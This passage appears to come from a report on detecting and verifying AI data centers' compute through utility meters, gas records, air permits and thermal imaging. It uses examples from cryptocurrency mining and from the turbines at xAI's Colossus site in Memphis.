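The mining cases apply to AI only to a limited extent, because TNB and BC Hydro were losing money and so had a reason to search. An AI developer that pays on time is a good customer, and as Parshall points out, a utility would probably look for one only if a regulator told it to. A regulator could order a search, but would also have to check that the utility carried it out properly.

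Some of the investigators' methods also relied on features specific to mining. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning. Electricity demand fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines. Mining machines need a constant connection to receive new work, whereas a computer training an AI model may be able to run for some time without one.

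### Power that the grid meter does not record

A utility's records cover only the electricity it supplies. Behind-the-meter generation is power made on a customer's own site, which the utility's meter does not record. For a site with its own generators, the inspector therefore needs three figures:

site's electricity use = power from the grid + power generated on site − power sent back to the grid

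Suppose gas turbines supply 30 MW of the 61.2 MW used by the imaginary site with 50,000 H100s. The utility's meter would record an average of 31.2 MW, and an inspector who relied on it would estimate about 25,500 chips. If the site had no grid connection, it would not appear in the utility's records at all. Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become a bigger problem if governments encourage data centers to bring their own generators.

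Gas turbines leave other records, however. Turbines producing 30 MW all year at 35 percent efficiency would burn about 2.7 million GJ of gas, or roughly 2.5 billion cubic feet. That is more than five times the amount at which a US gas distributor has to list a customer in its federal emissions report. The turbines would also release about 136,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough that the site itself would have to report its emissions.

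The inspector can use the gas bill to estimate the missing electricity, but the estimate depends on the turbines' efficiency. The same gas would produce about 26 MW at 30 percent efficiency and 34 MW at 40 percent, and the difference would power about 7,000 H100s. A meter on the generators would be much more accurate. In the United States, power plants also report their output to EIA. The agency used generation data from five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania when it looked into cryptocurrency mining.

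Air permits can reveal generators before they start running. A permit application typically gives the number, type and size of the turbines, so the inspector can work out the most power they could produce. It doesn't show how much they will be used. Many data centers have permits for diesel generators that run for only a few hours a year, in tests and power cuts, so adding up all the permitted capacity would greatly overstate the supply.

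Permits are also useful only if operators apply for them. The AI developer xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before the site had its full grid connection, and used gas turbines to make up the difference. According to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, 20 of the turbines had no permit and were discovered only because civil-society groups paid for flights over the site. ARI also states that these turbines ran at double their permitted capacity, which is hard to reconcile with their having no permit. Colossus now draws 150 MW from the grid, but while the turbines were making up the shortfall, the utility's meter would have recorded only part of the site's electricity use.

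The Memphis case is evidence that flights can help check a known site, but it doesn't test whether they can find a hidden one. Colossus was already famous, so the groups knew where to send the aircraft. The flights revealed a source of power missing from the permit records, and an inspector could then have asked for records of the site's gas deliveries to work out how much electricity the turbines had produced.

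Thermal images can show which turbines are running, because their exhaust is hot. One image covers only a moment, but a series over several weeks would test a claim that the turbines were only for emergencies. Infrared cameras can also detect heat from the data center itself, whether its electricity comes from the grid or from a generator next door. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at about the same temperature all day, since chips that run constantly need constant cooling. This could help find a site with no electricity account, although other buildings with round-the-clock cooling would look similar.

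For a site without a grid connection, the inspector could start with a list of the gas suppliers' largest customers instead of the electricity utility's. The inspector would again remove the known power stations and factories, then investigate the remaining customers. In another country, the inspector would need that government's permission to see the gas records, as with the electricity records, but satellites could take thermal images without it.
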